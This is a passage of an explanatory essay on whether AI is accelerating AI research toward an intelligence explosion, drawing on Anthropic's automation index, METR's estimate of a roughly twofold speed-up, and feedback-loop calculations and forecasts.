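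With capable enough robots, AI systems might eventually build the chip factories and power stations too. That would be much closer to what von Neumann's automaton did. Software can double its number of copies in the time it takes to load the weights onto spare processors, but factories and power stations take far longer to build. Local opposition can also stop construction, as it did for at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

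### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

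All of these figures are Anthropic's own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure Claude's share of the work, not its effect on progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

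OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the futurist Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*.

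METR published the newest figures in a report on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimates that progress has been about 2 times as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It guesses that AI caused around 80% of the increase, in which case progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

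thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* contrasts METR's figure with lower, earlier estimates of at least 1.5 times, published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. Part of the increase comes from including unreleased models. Looking only at Anthropic's released models, you can still argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

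This is better evidence than a company's description of its own progress, but it has large gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying that publishing it might help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation could instead make METR's estimate too low.

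Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity differs from the company's pace. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run or a reviewer.

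Doubling the pace is a large gain, but far less than you would expect if every agent were a full researcher. If each produced 42 times a person's weekly output, 30,000 agents would do the work of 1.26 million people. With λ at 0.6, even a hundredfold increase in research labour should make algorithmic progress about 16 times as fast. Either the agents contribute much less than human researchers or computing power and supervision are holding them back, and probably both. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

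### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up a company's AI development without starting an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that increasing AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues apply a stricter test by asking whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But training compute may still have been growing, in which case the figures can't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

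Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength by tracing one improvement through it. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With λ/β equal to 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double effective research effort, which means each point must raise effort by at least about 15%.

The evidence suggests a lower number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI had little or no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a 9% gain per point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48%, less than the required 100%.

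Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. They call the calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. The two estimates can be reconciled because the result depends heavily on how much AI raises productivity. If the real improvement over those 16 points was 1.5-fold instead of fourfold, the loop would have to be about six times stronger, which is within Naam's range.

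The November figures make the calculation look out of date. If the rise in self-reported productivity from 4 to 12 times were real and all of it increased research effort, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about seven points above the older one. But the polls are too unreliable to support that conclusion. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this finding and changed its mind several times during the investigation.

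The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also summarises their argument that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last. The model predicts this when ideas get harder to find and companies compensate by spending more. It's compatible with METR's result, because rising spending and help from AI could both be speeding up research.

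Forecasts also vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records at prediction, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since a system could build its successor without starting an explosion if each successor were only slightly better.

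### Whether an explosion needs open-ended innovation

AI research could start to accelerate without open-ended innovation. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency. Researchers needed many new methods to achieve this, but they never had to invent a new measure of success, because the target stayed at GPT-2's level. A system that only searches for better scores, as AlphaEvolve does, could in principle continue the same kind of work.

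Patel thinks AI research suits such systems particularly well. He compares it to the mathematics that AI is now good at, where persistence and wide reading turn up results that people had missed, and he notes that researchers can check whether a new method works. The comparison is persuasive for small experiments. But checking a Lean proof takes little computing power, while checking a new way to train frontier models can take a large training run. Verifying an AI researcher's work may therefore use the same scarce computing power that Whitfill and Wu worry about.

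Improving the parts that are easy to check also has limits. Suppose a company spends half its training compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency would only double. Other improvements have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, which limits gains like those on Anthropic's training-code task. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until something AI can't improve holds it back.

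They also think AI might get much better at AI research while other skills lag behind. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with finding algorithms, so models could become superb at optimisation, coding and mathematics but improve slowly at work where success is hard to measure. That would be narrower than the intelligence explosion Good described, since his machine surpasses people at everything. It could still greatly affect the economy, and progress in the narrow skills might spread to other skills.

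Open-ended innovation becomes more important the longer the process has to run without people. Each time models outgrow a benchmark, somebody has to decide what to measure next. People still make most of those decisions, and even the Red Queen Gödel Machine relies on human judgement. While this remains true, extra copies can't speed up that step in the loop. A system could take over the step only if it could create good standards of its own, which would put it on the empty top rung of Cao and Yang's ladder.

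A narrow search might also find something much broader. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while optimising only for benchmark scores, finds an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates its own weights while in use. But the first, crude version of such an algorithm might score badly, and a search for high scores discards stepping stones of this kind.
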